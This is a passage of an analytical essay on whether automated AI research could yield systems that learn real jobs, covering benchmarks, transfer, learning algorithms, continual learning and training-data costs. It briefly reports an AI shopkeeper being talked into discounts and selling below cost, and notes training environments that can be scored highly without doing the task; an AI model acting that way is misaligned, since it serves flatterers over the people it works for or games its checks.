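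Performance on the design task had nevertheless improved over the year. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A program can't grade the design of an evaluation, so this improvement looks like the kind of transfer that Amodei expects. But AI companies design evaluations every day, and the models could have learned the skill from training aimed directly at it. Grading philosophical arguments is a better test of transfer, perhaps because it is further from the companies' interests.

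### Controlling a robot

Controlling a robot is even further from mathematics and code. Anthropic tested how well general-purpose language models can do it and found that they are improving quickly.

This is remarkable because robots usually learn through coverage, with hundreds of demonstrations for each task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that a person performs the task by operating the robot remotely, and a model then learns from those demonstrations. The roboticist had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but more video demonstrations were enough. A language model that can do some tasks without demonstrations must be using things it learned elsewhere, such as what a door is for or how to read a camera image.

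How much skill has carried over depends on what the model controls. In Anthropic's tests, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. They could complete real navigation and object-handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the body, or used simple tools to work out where they were. Route planning carries over from text much more easily than balance does. When a separate controller handles balance, success shows that the language model gave sensible instructions, but the physical skill still came from practice.

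*Robot-Use Agents* notes two other difficulties. Language models pause to think between commands, which slows the robot, and they may be less reliable than standard robotic systems. Reliability matters most where a mistake could hurt someone. The author expects developers to overcome both difficulties.

### Work that people pay for

The tests closest to Reed's concern use tasks from real jobs, and their results differ widely. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared an AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under 48% of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

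The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, gave a very different impression. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small games. The projects had taken them about 29 hours on average. For 2.5% of the projects, the best AI agent produced work that a reasonable client would have accepted. Some agents delivered damaged files or left out parts of the job.

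Both tests cover paid work, and the scores come from the same few months. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because GDPval measures how well the AI's document compares with another, while the Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the finished product. Differences in training material explain a good deal of the rest. AI companies had been paying professionals to write polished documents with marking criteria, which is nearly what GDPval tests. They had much less practice material for design work that involves moving between several programs, looking at the result and correcting it. A year has passed since then, and today's models would probably do better on both tests. But such a wide gap would be hard to explain if one general skill accounted for most of the performance on both.

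Running a business requires even more of what automatic tests leave out. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and answered customers, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let staff talk it into discounts. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too eager to please. If so, a habit learned in training carried over to the shop and did harm there.

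Later that year, newer Claude models ran the shop with better records and stricter procedures, and losing weeks became rare. People could still talk the system into bad deals. Because the models, tools and rules changed at the same time, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from greater ability.

The most recent figures come from AI companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's research and where they remain weak. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection.

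*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work. It compares the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, as implied by its benchmark scores, with the equivalent length for real work inside the company. The benchmark figure is 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam also estimates that the best models should have reached 26.7 hours by September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

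Such large ratios can be misleading because some real assignments are impossible to complete as stated. Naam discusses this objection, and the formula for the time horizon shows how much it could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Now add enough impossible tasks to make up 15% of the total at every length. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the model must complete 94% of the possible tasks. Its odds of success on those must rise from 4:1 to 16:1, so its 80% horizon shrinks fivefold. If 19% of the tasks are impossible, the horizon shrinks about 32-fold, nearly the whole gap Naam found at OpenAI. At 20%, no model could have an 80% horizon. A 50% horizon would be a much safer basis for this comparison.

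How the gap changes over time is more informative than its size. If the horizon doubles every *D* months in both settings, and is *R* times longer on benchmarks, then real work lags by

*D* × log₂ *R*

months. With *D* = 3.6 and *R* = 33, the lag is about 18 months. On those figures, models would do today's benchmark tasks in real offices by the middle of 2028, and the general-skill explanation would look right. But the gap has been growing. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. That favours Reed, since ability seems to be rising fastest on the kind of task that companies can most easily turn into practice. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and staff may have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them.

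### What the models had already learned from outside

The frontier models had already learned from users, experts and purchased tasks, so none of their results shows what a laboratory cut off from such outside input would produce. When a new model gets better at designing evaluations or running a shop, the improvement may have transferred from mathematics and code, or the company may have bought training data for similar tasks. Outsiders can't tell which, because companies rarely publish what their models trained on.

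Improvement on messy work is therefore weaker evidence against Reed than it first appears, because he expects it wherever companies pay for practice. The failures persisted despite this outside help, which makes them a bigger problem for his opponents.

Automated researchers in a sealed laboratory could still get more transfer than today's companies do, because they would have more reason to look for it. A company that can hire a hundred accountants has little reason to spend a year finding out how to teach a model accounting through mathematics, but the automated researchers would have no accountants to hire. The small controlled experiments are the closest match to this situation, because the researchers decided exactly what the model practised. In those experiments, practising mathematics helped with programming and science but often did little for subjects the model barely knew. Those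 models were trained with the methods of 2025, and a different learning algorithm might produce more transfer.

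## Could automated researchers find a learning algorithm that works on any task?

A model trained only on mathematics and code will probably be bad at accounting. Forethought accepts this but doesn't think it matters much. In its scenario, the automated researchers look for a better learning algorithm rather than trying to build a model that already knows accounting. The resulting system picks up accounting after it is deployed and sees some accounts.

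### Transferring the algorithm instead of the model

The argument depends on the difference between a trained model and the learning algorithm that produced it. Suppose a learning algorithm *L* produces a model, *L*(chess), by training on chess. That model can't play Go, but the same algorithm can start again on Go and produce a new model, *L*(Go), that may play very well. Forethought thinks that sceptics confuse transferring a trained model to a new task with transferring the learning algorithm, and that only the first kind of transfer is rare.

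One example is AlphaZero, a single algorithm that mastered both chess and Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human learning evolved on the savanna, where nobody needed string theory, yet some people now learn it. Forethought adds the condition that the algorithm must not look highly specialised to the field where researchers developed it.

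Both machine examples needed a lot of data in the new field. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. When Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied the transformer to images in 2020, they first trained it on about 1.3 million pictures, and it did slightly worse than older networks designed for vision. It overtook them only after training on between 14 million and 300 million pictures. So an algorithm can work in a new field but learn slowly there, and Forethought's argument depends on one that learns fast.

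That leaves people as the only example of fast learning that carried over so widely. But the human brain evolved in the physical and social world and later turned out to be good at abstract symbols. An isolated laboratory would have to go in the opposite direction, from symbols to the physical and social world. Human learning also suits every modern job, but that is less surprising than it sounds, because people invented those jobs and had to be able to learn them.

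The examples may also suffer from survivorship bias, because people are more likely to remember the transformer than algorithms that never left the field they came from. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) points out that adjusting a reinforcement learning algorithm's settings for a sufficiently new kind of task, such as moving from video games to robots, takes substantial effort, expertise and computing power. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that reinforcement learning often borrows algorithms from other kinds of machine learning even though they suit it badly.

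Forethought can reply that the laboratory needs only one algorithm that transfers, however many fail. The 2025 article on control tasks introduces one such algorithm, Dreamer, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Because of the bias, we still shouldn't expect a typical new algorithm to transfer, so the laboratory would need a good way to recognise one that does.

### Four routes to faster learning

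Forethought expects that by the end of a software intelligence explosion, AI will be able to learn real-world tasks from as little data as people need, or less. It describes four ways this could happen.

One route is a better algorithm for training a network from scratch. Humans learn efficiently, so efficient learning is possible, and an intelligence explosion would fit many years of research into one year. But Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much learning efficiency has improved so far, and is unsure whether this route would reach the human level.

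Forethought is more hopeful about in-context learning, the ability of today's models to learn quickly from their prompts. These models can carry their conclusions forward only as words, and Forethought expects them to need "neuralese", a running record of internal numbers that could hold half-formed ideas. Forethought describes this in a footnote as an in-between case, where training would store a learning algorithm in the model's parameters and the model's temporary internal state would store what it learned on the job. This might require a change in network design as big as the transformer.

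Synthetic data could also help an algorithm learn more from a small amount of real data. Forethought mentions EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan its moves. After the equivalent of two hours of play per game, it reached 109% of the human reference score on the median Atari game tested.

If deep learning is the obstacle, huge numbers of automated researchers could look for an alternative. The difficulty would depend on how much they had to replace. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by Scott Alexander, dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017. A replacement for the transformer would therefore compete with nine years of refinements, and a replacement for deep learning would compete with sixteen.

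If the four routes were independent and each had a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 94%. But they could all fail for the same reason, because each requires the researchers to tell a better learner from a worse one, and Reed doubts that the researchers could do this in isolation.

### Choosing between learners inside a data centre

Reed asks how automated researchers could compare continual learning algorithms "without a real problem set to test it on". Forethought proposes that the researchers develop a learning technique on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics. They would then test whether it also learns quickly on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system, and on a few real-world tasks. They would repeat this until they found a technique that transfers.

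Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate algorithm in 1,000 learns quickly on every task, and that the rest pass each digital test by luck half the time. After ten different tests, about half of the candidates that have passed them all are truly general. After twenty, the general ones outnumber the lucky ones by about 1,000 to 1, so digital tests would be enough to find a general algorithm.

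Now suppose that one candidate in 100 learns quickly only on tasks that a computer can restart at will and score at once. Nearly every digital task is like this, so these candidates pass every digital test. They outnumber the general learners by ten to one, and a million more digital tests wouldn't change that ratio. But if a digital-only learner has a 30% chance of passing each real-world test, the general learners would outnumber them by nearly four to one after three such tests, and by about 40 to one after five.

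Reed's objection is therefore strong against a laboratory with no outside contact, but much weaker against one with a little. Forethought assumes some contact, expecting AI companies to have a few real tasks to test on and to build virtual tasks using what they know from the internet, paid experts and customers. It also points out that evolution did not select for the ability to do mathematics, whereas the companies would be aiming for transfer and could measure it.

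Even a sealed laboratory could use old records to test a learner on real problems. It could show the learner the first fifty cases in a hospital's archive and score its predictions on the next thousand. It could also remove a subject from the training text and measure how many pages a new model needs to learn it. But these tests measure prediction, and an archive is a poor test of learning by trial and error because it doesn't show what would have happened to a patient who got a different treatment.

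### Rein's perfect algorithm

In May 2026 David Rein supported the same conclusion with a thought experiment. He suggested that a company with a perfect training algorithm could reach superintelligence using existing data. Herbie Bradley objected that inventing the algorithm would itself require data, and that the thought experiment assumes a miracle.

In a mathematical sense, a perfect learner exists. Ray Solomonoff described one in the 1960s. It predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far. A program that is *l* bits long gets a weight of 2^−*l*, so simple explanations count for more. If the sequence consists of zeros and ones, and the shortest program that describes the process behind it is *K* bits long, the learner's expected squared errors over all future time add up to at most about 0.35 × *K*. It learns any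 process that a computer could simulate, and it learns simple ones quickly.

No computer can run this learner, because calculating the weights would require knowing what every possible program will eventually do. The guarantee also covers only prediction, so it doesn't show that the learner would choose good actions. Rein's thought experiment shows that existing data may contain far more than current models get out of it. But Bradley is right that it leaves out the difficult part, finding an approximation that a real data centre can run.

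His point about data is a weaker objection. The data needed to invent a learning algorithm is mostly results from training runs, which a lab with enough chips can produce itself. The lab needs outside data mainly to check that it is testing algorithms on the right problems.

A perfect algorithm also couldn't recover facts that the existing data doesn't determine. For example, it couldn't tell from last year's records what a particular customer will want next spring. It might closely predict what customers in general will want, and it could then ask that particular customer.

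### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some people think a mathematical proof already rules out a learning algorithm that is good at everything. David Wolpert published a no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a similar one for search methods in 1997. According to the learning theorem, any two algorithms have the same average accuracy on cases outside their training data if the average gives equal weight to every way the world could be.

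Suppose a learner has studied some examples and has to predict the answers to *n* new yes-or-no questions. There are 2^*n* possible sets of answers. Whatever the learner predicts for a given question, exactly half of those sets agree with it, so its average accuracy over all the sets is 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

In most of the worlds in this average, past data don't help predict the future. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there are 2^1000 possible sets of answers, but fewer than 2^900 computer programs shorter than 900 bits. So fewer than one set in 2^100 follows a pattern that such a program could express. Almost all the others look like noise, and no learner could learn anything useful from them. The theorem would undermine Forethought's argument only if real tasks were drawn evenly from all these possible sets, with no structure in common.

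Real tasks seem to share structure. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real-world data is mostly much simpler than the average dataset the theorem covers, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. They found that networks designed for images could also learn patterns in seemingly unrelated kinds of data.

The theorem still gives Forethought a reason for caution. A learner is efficient because it favours some patterns over others, and it can favour the wrong ones. For example, many vision networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Rearranging the pixels in the same way in every picture loses no information, but the assumption stops helping, so the network needs more examples. A learner suited to instant, accurate feedback could be at a similar disadvantage in a job where feedback is late and often wrong.

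### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Forethought treats the human brain as evidence that efficient learning is possible. Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* and argues that there is a compact algorithm like the brain's that researchers have yet to discover. He expects this algorithm to replace language models, which he thinks will never reach superintelligence.

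His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and consists of about 100 million repeating units. The genome is too small to hold separate instructions for every skill, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people developed farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

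Byrnes thinks that most of his colleagues underestimate how different a brain-like AI would be. In a comment on *Foom and Doom 1*, he says that when asked how AI will learn to run a restaurant, they describe collecting emails and files from successful restaurants, or building a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. Human restaurant owners don't learn that way. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would work out how to do the job itself, much as a person gets used to a new remote-controlled robot within a few hours. It might start out knowing nothing about cryptocurrency and, after a day of reading and experimenting, understand it better than any expert.

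His other estimates are extreme. He guesses that training a brain-like AI to human level would take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. He thinks that once the approach had produced anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of further research and at most about two calendar years. His guess for when this might happen is "probably 5–25 years".

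Another forum user objected that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, which suggests that they have all hit the same limit. A second replied that this might be a limit of the whole approach, in which case it would not apply to brains. A third saw no reason to expect the discovery within ten years, since neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's algorithm.

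Byrnes had anticipated a version of this last objection. He wrote that valuable ideas sometimes go undiscovered for decades, and that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved it, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof. Their success shows that a search with AI can find something that people missed in a long search, but it also counts against Byrnes's prediction that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like a code library or a search engine. He expects people to find the brain-like algorithm, so his argument supports Forethought's view that the algorithm exists but contradicts its view of who will discover it.

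The cortex shows that a physical system can learn efficiently, but not that the system is simple enough for anyone to find soon. As one commenter noted, a short genome can still rely on complicated machinery in the cell to build what it describes. Byrnes's estimates of computing power and research time go well beyond this evidence.

### Learning rules that machines discovered

Researchers have used computers to search for learning algorithms for years, and their results give some direct evidence on whether such algorithms transfer to new tasks. In 2022 Luke Metz and colleagues at Google introduced VeLO, a small neural network that acts as an optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training data. They trained it on a wide variety of small tasks, using as much computing power as one Google AI chip would provide in about 4,000 months. Without any tuning, VeLO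 beat a standard optimiser on most of 83 test tasks, even though they had tuned the standard optimiser's learning rate for each task. It did badly on models and training runs much larger than those used to train it. Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO again in 2023 and found that it did need some tuning and wasn't reliably faster or better than other optimisers.

A team at Google DeepMind had more success with reinforcement learning. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) had a computer discover a learning rule using only toy problems. The rule also worked on Atari games, though not as well as the best rules designed by people.

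A 2025 *Nature* paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues scaled this up by letting hundreds of agents learn different games at the same time. A single neural network determined how each agent updated its behaviour and predictions after every experience. The network began at random, so its first updates were useless. The researchers repeatedly measured how well the agents learned and adjusted the network to make them learn better. Under the resulting rule, agents made predictions that no person had defined, some of which anticipated large rewards.

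The team discovered the first version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They then used it, without further adjustment, to train new agents in two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The discovered rules beat or matched the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks. The team added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the discovery environments to produce a second version, Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that had not been used to discover either. The rules worked in environments where the agents saw and did radically different things, and for agents with many more parameters than those used in discovery. Using more environments, and more varied and complex ones, during discovery produced better rules.

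This is the best experimental support for Forethought's distinction. An agent that has learned an Atari game can't play NetHack, but the rule that trained it can train another agent to do so. The benefit of variety also supports Reed's claim that a good learner needs a diverse set of problems to develop on. But all of this variety came from software, which an isolated laboratory could keep producing.

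All of these environments were also games that had a score and could be restarted. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the digital-only learners in the calculation above, which would have passed all its tests. It also trained each agent from scratch with plenty of practice, whereas Forethought's argument depends on a learning rule that works after a few weeks in a real office.

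Researchers also use language models to search for learning algorithms. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes AI agents that started from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, and evaluated 64 candidate replacements. They found changes that substantially improved scores on mathematical reasoning. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) set a more ambitious goal by asking a model for a completely new algorithm with its own learning signal, to replace the ones that the field has used for decades.

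These projects show that AI can already propose and test learning algorithms without a person designing each one. However, an algorithm that raises mathematics scores has passed only the first step of Forethought's procedure. A useful next experiment would test whether the best of the 64 candidates also learns to use unfamiliar accounting software from fewer attempts.

### Can current models learn after they leave?

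A good way of learning is of little use to Forethought if the learning stops when training ends, as it mostly does at present. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model during a conversation that it did well doesn't change its parameters, which developers set before release.

Developers could keep training the model while people use it, but networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), a network that forgets one task while learning a second can typically do both well if it is trained on them together. The cause therefore usually isn't a lack of room, which suggests that a better training method could fix the problem. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram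 Javed*.

Others think models won't need to change their parameters. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, argued in 2025 that continual learning would come from giving models much more information about a person's work, and more computing power to use it. It gave the example of its own archive, which was about 500,000 tokens long and would already fit into some models' prompts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* likewise expects good memory systems to replace parameter updates for most practical purposes.

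Byrnes disagrees. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it will fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A person who studies for a few weeks can build each day on what she has already learned, but the model's parameters never change. Each time it produces a word, it has to make sense of the textbooks again within a fixed number of layers of calculation, and Byrnes thinks there are too few layers for a long chain of new ideas.

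One of his critics replied that the model can write notes to itself. It might write down a good explanation of matrices and use it to reach the next idea, and reinforcement learning could make it better at this. Byrnes answered that such notes are just one more textbook. The critic agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought AI research might not require them to learn anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics on the job. Another participant asked whether letting the network's first layer read the final layer's output from the previous step would help. This design is close to the neuralese that Forethought is relying on.

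Experiments give some support to both sides. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with fixed parameters on 97 tasks. An agent using the model Mistral Large succeeded on 6.4% of attempts without a memory, 10.3% with a memory of past experience and 17.0% with stored instruction. Of the 84 tasks that the agent without a memory never solved, the agent with instruction solved 22. But the chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts was 3.1% in all three cases, so memory did not make the agent more reliable by that measure. Mistral Large did best, at 28.9%, when it read a memory built up by a different model, Claude Sonnet, so what one AI learns can help another, at least when it is written down.

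Memory can also do harm. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) found that retained experience saved agents from repeating exploration but could lead them to skip checks the current task required.

Changing a model's parameters sometimes works better than in-context learning. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains a model while people are using it. The agent gets only one attempt at each situation, because the real world can't be reset, so the system stores the agent's experiences and trains on them repeatedly. On the one adversarial task they tested, what the agent learned this way carried over better to later situations than in-context learning did, and the agent forgot less.

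*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods and found that none was best for everything. Prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but got worse on later tasks. Compressing the context made the model more efficient but not much better at learning new tasks. Online reinforcement learning was best at keeping up with changed facts, but noisy rewards could disrupt it. The researchers concluded that continual learning is not a single ability, and that different kinds of change call for different kinds of update.

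This counts against the idea of one algorithm for every task, but may not rule it out. People also have more than one way of remembering things, and an AI system could combine several methods and learn when to use each. Reed is right that nobody yet has an AI that learns a new job as a capable person does. But these are early results from small research teams, and we can infer little from them about what a very large number of automated researchers could achieve.

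### From software to workshops and wards

If automated researchers found an algorithm that learns new software as fast as a person does, AI could do most office work fairly soon afterwards. Much of that work already happens on a computer, and the algorithm could practise on similar programs before starting a job. Forethought thinks people could gather the remaining data within months.

Extending such an algorithm to physical work would be harder. Transformer reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. They say the cars improved through a similar process of repeated practice, but safety and other practical limits made each round much slower, so a process that took hours for chess has taken decades on the road. A better algorithm would reduce the number of miles a car needs to learn from, but a crash would be just as serious, and regulators would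 probably still want to see many safe miles before letting the car carry passengers.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also want a much better learner, but they are sceptical of using simulation to prepare it for the world. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that whatever an agent has learned will need constant correction. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, even a good learner will have to do most of its learning in the real world.

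Work with people adds the problem that they react to whoever is dealing with them. A negotiator's opponents, for example, change their tactics once they understand hers. Feedback can also be slow, and a manager may wait a year to find out whether a promotion was wise. Online reinforcement learning already has difficulty with noisy rewards in experiments, and the rewards in this kind of work are both noisy and late. None of the discovered learning rules described here has been tested under similar conditions.

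Byrnes thinks people exaggerate such difficulties. In a passage Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Byrnes argues that a truly general AI will be able to fit into a new economy immediately, as skilled and enterprising immigrants do. The comparison is good for an AI that has already spent some time at work. But an immigrant surgeon arrives with thirty years' experience of bodies, colleagues and patients, and mainly has to learn the local customs. An AI straight out of an isolated data centre would only have read about such work, so it would probably need longer than the surgeon, even if it could learn as well as she does.

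## Can practice be simulated, and how long would it take to gather?

Even an AI system that learns well needs practice to learn from. AI companies can get some of this practice without waiting for customers, by generating it on their own chips, paying people to build or record more, and, at much greater expense, running their own businesses.

### Practice made inside the data centre

Self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, needs no human games, only rules that determine who has won. The program plays against a copy of itself that improves whenever the program does, so the practice doesn't become too easy.

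Self-play has worked best in games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe even against people the program has never played. That guarantee disappears when several players can help or hurt one another. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program from scratch on Diplomacy, a board game about European alliances, in a version where players can't talk. It became superhuman at a two-player variant. In the full seven-player game, it learned a strategy that was incompatible with the play of programs trained on human games. Copies of a program that play only one another can settle on conventions that nobody else follows. Office work is more like the seven-player game, because success depends on what colleagues and customers expect. The Diplomacy result is better evidence for Reed's view than his own defeats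 at Twilight Imperium.

Besides using self-play, a company can make synthetic data by keeping a model's attempts that pass a verifier, or by having a model write new training text from real documents. For example, the model could turn a software manual into exercises. Forethought notes that training on purely synthetic data often works less well than training on a mix that includes some human data. Even so, Transformer reports guesses that the companies spend about 20% of their computing power on generating data.

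A verifier isn't enough if the task is far too hard. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when they all fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^64.

A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but at 0.1% the chance is only 6%. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, heard that developers want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Training in a data centre can therefore improve a skill that a model partly has. For a skill it lacks, the model needs easier tasks to start on, or a person to demonstrate the skill.

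### Environments and demonstrations

To train a model to book accommodation, engineers might build a copy of a website like Airbnb, with invented listings, prices and filters. The model gets a description of the page and can click or type. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a certain city on certain dates, and a grading program checks the answer. Someone then has to find and fix ways to get a high score without doing the task, which usually takes many rounds. A copy of Excel or a website can support hundreds of tasks, whereas programming environments often contain just one.

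According to SemiAnalysis, a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack, the workplace messaging service. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, and the computing needed to use them costs extra. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480, or $2,400 if a company uses the task five times. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in arguing against cheap ones, but at these prices a company that buys a cheap, faulty task can waste more on computing than it saves on the task.

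These prices are low enough for a company to cover a large part of the economy. American government statisticians divide work into 867 detailed occupations. Suppose each needs 1,000 tasks (an invented figure) at $2,000 apiece, plus $2,400 of computing per task. The tasks would cost about $3.8 billion in total, and ten elaborate software copies for each occupation would add $2.6 billion. By comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

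The companies also buy demonstrations from people who have done the job. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) described a secretive OpenAI project called Mercury, which was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour. They wrote instructions for a task, such as modelling a company's restructuring or initial public offering, then built the financial model in Excel, following industry conventions down to the margins and the italics for percentages. Each banker was expected to submit one model a week and correct it after a review.

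A hundred people working at that rate would produce about 5,000 models a year. Even if each model took a full 40-hour week, their pay would total only about $31 million. Forethought uses financial models to illustrate a gap in existing data. A company may have plenty of finished spreadsheets but few records of how anyone built them. Project Mercury fills that gap, but it doesn't teach the AI how to calm a client whose sale has just fallen through.

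Suppliers of this kind of work have grown quickly. Mercor, one of the largest, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). It pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the experts. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

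Quality is harder to buy than quantity. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was not. Some contractors may have a language model do the job. An AI researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that AI companies in China have started to measure what they gain from purchased data and have blacklisted some suppliers.

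A bigger doubt is whether any list of tasks can cover a job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to classify images was a textbook problem. Patel thinks this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next small problem will be different too. Patel argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every part of their day. If Patel is right, training an AI on a thousand tasks per occupation would produce a useful assistant but not a replacement for the biologist, unless the AI could learn the rest at work.

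### A thousand people for four months

Recordings of ordinary work would capture many of the small problems that nobody thinks to put in an environment. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, with the whole world cooperating. That would give about 333 years of experience per job, or roughly eight forty-year careers. Covering all 867 occupations would take 867,000 people, about one American worker in 200. Paying each of them $20,000 on top of their wages would cost $17 billion.

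The estimate is sound as arithmetic, but a thousand short records are a poor substitute for eight careers in jobs where results take a long time. Suppose a decision takes *d* months to produce a result and the recording lasts *T* months. Only decisions from the first *T* − *d* months will have a recorded result, so their share is

1 − *d*/*T*.

With *T* = 4, the recording includes the results of 75% of decisions that take one month to play out, 25% of those that take three months, and none of those that take four months or longer. Recording more people doesn't help, because head cameras worn by a thousand loan officers from May to August still wouldn't capture a borrower defaulting two years later. Old files can fill part of the gap, because the bank knows which of its loans from 2020 went bad, even though nobody filmed the officers who approved them.

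Recordings are also weak on rare events. An emergency that a pilot meets once in a forty-year career would appear about eight times in 333 years of recordings. If only one pilot in a hundred ever meets it, the chance that it appears at all is about 8%. Airlines already solve this problem with simulators. Engineers understand flight well enough to let pilots practise a simulated engine failure as often as they like, and an AI could practise the same way. Nobody understands a company's office politics well enough to simulate them like this.

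Some jobs, such as running a central bank, don't have a thousand people to record. For skills specific to one role, Forethought expects the AI to follow the person who does the job, as an apprentice would, and accepts that this would be slower. There are plenty of therapists and lawyers, but their clients may not want to be filmed.

Watching is also different from practising. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed programs that learn by copying an expert. Such a program's first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it has nothing to copy and makes more mistakes. If it errs with a small probability ε at each step and never recovers, the expected number of bad steps in a task of *T* steps is roughly ε*T*²/2. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and a task of 1,000 steps, it would average nearly 50 bad steps, compared with 0.1 for a program that recovered at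 once. The next year, they and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the program act and asking the expert what to do in the situations it reached. This works, but someone has to supervise the program while it learns, so a company would need some apprenticeship as well as the recordings.

### Laboratories as employers

An AI company that owned a workplace could let its models act there and see the results months later. It would have to persuade its own staff, but not another firm's management. Reed credits Scott Alexander with the idea that tests of AI will eventually be real businesses. On this view, the only informative "RestaurantBench" would be to open a restaurant and try to keep it open.

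A hundred restaurants would let the company compare a hundred ways of running one. Each would still need a lease and a kitchen, and running them in parallel would not shorten the wait for a full year of results. The expense may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because restaurants bring in revenue, which purchased recordings don't do by themselves. Reed also cites David Oks, who thinks AI is more likely to displace workers through fully automated firms than through existing firms that adopt it. If so, companies may build such firms for profit and get the training data as a by-product. Early evidence from Anthropic's office shop, which lost money, suggests that companies would first lose some money learning to run them.

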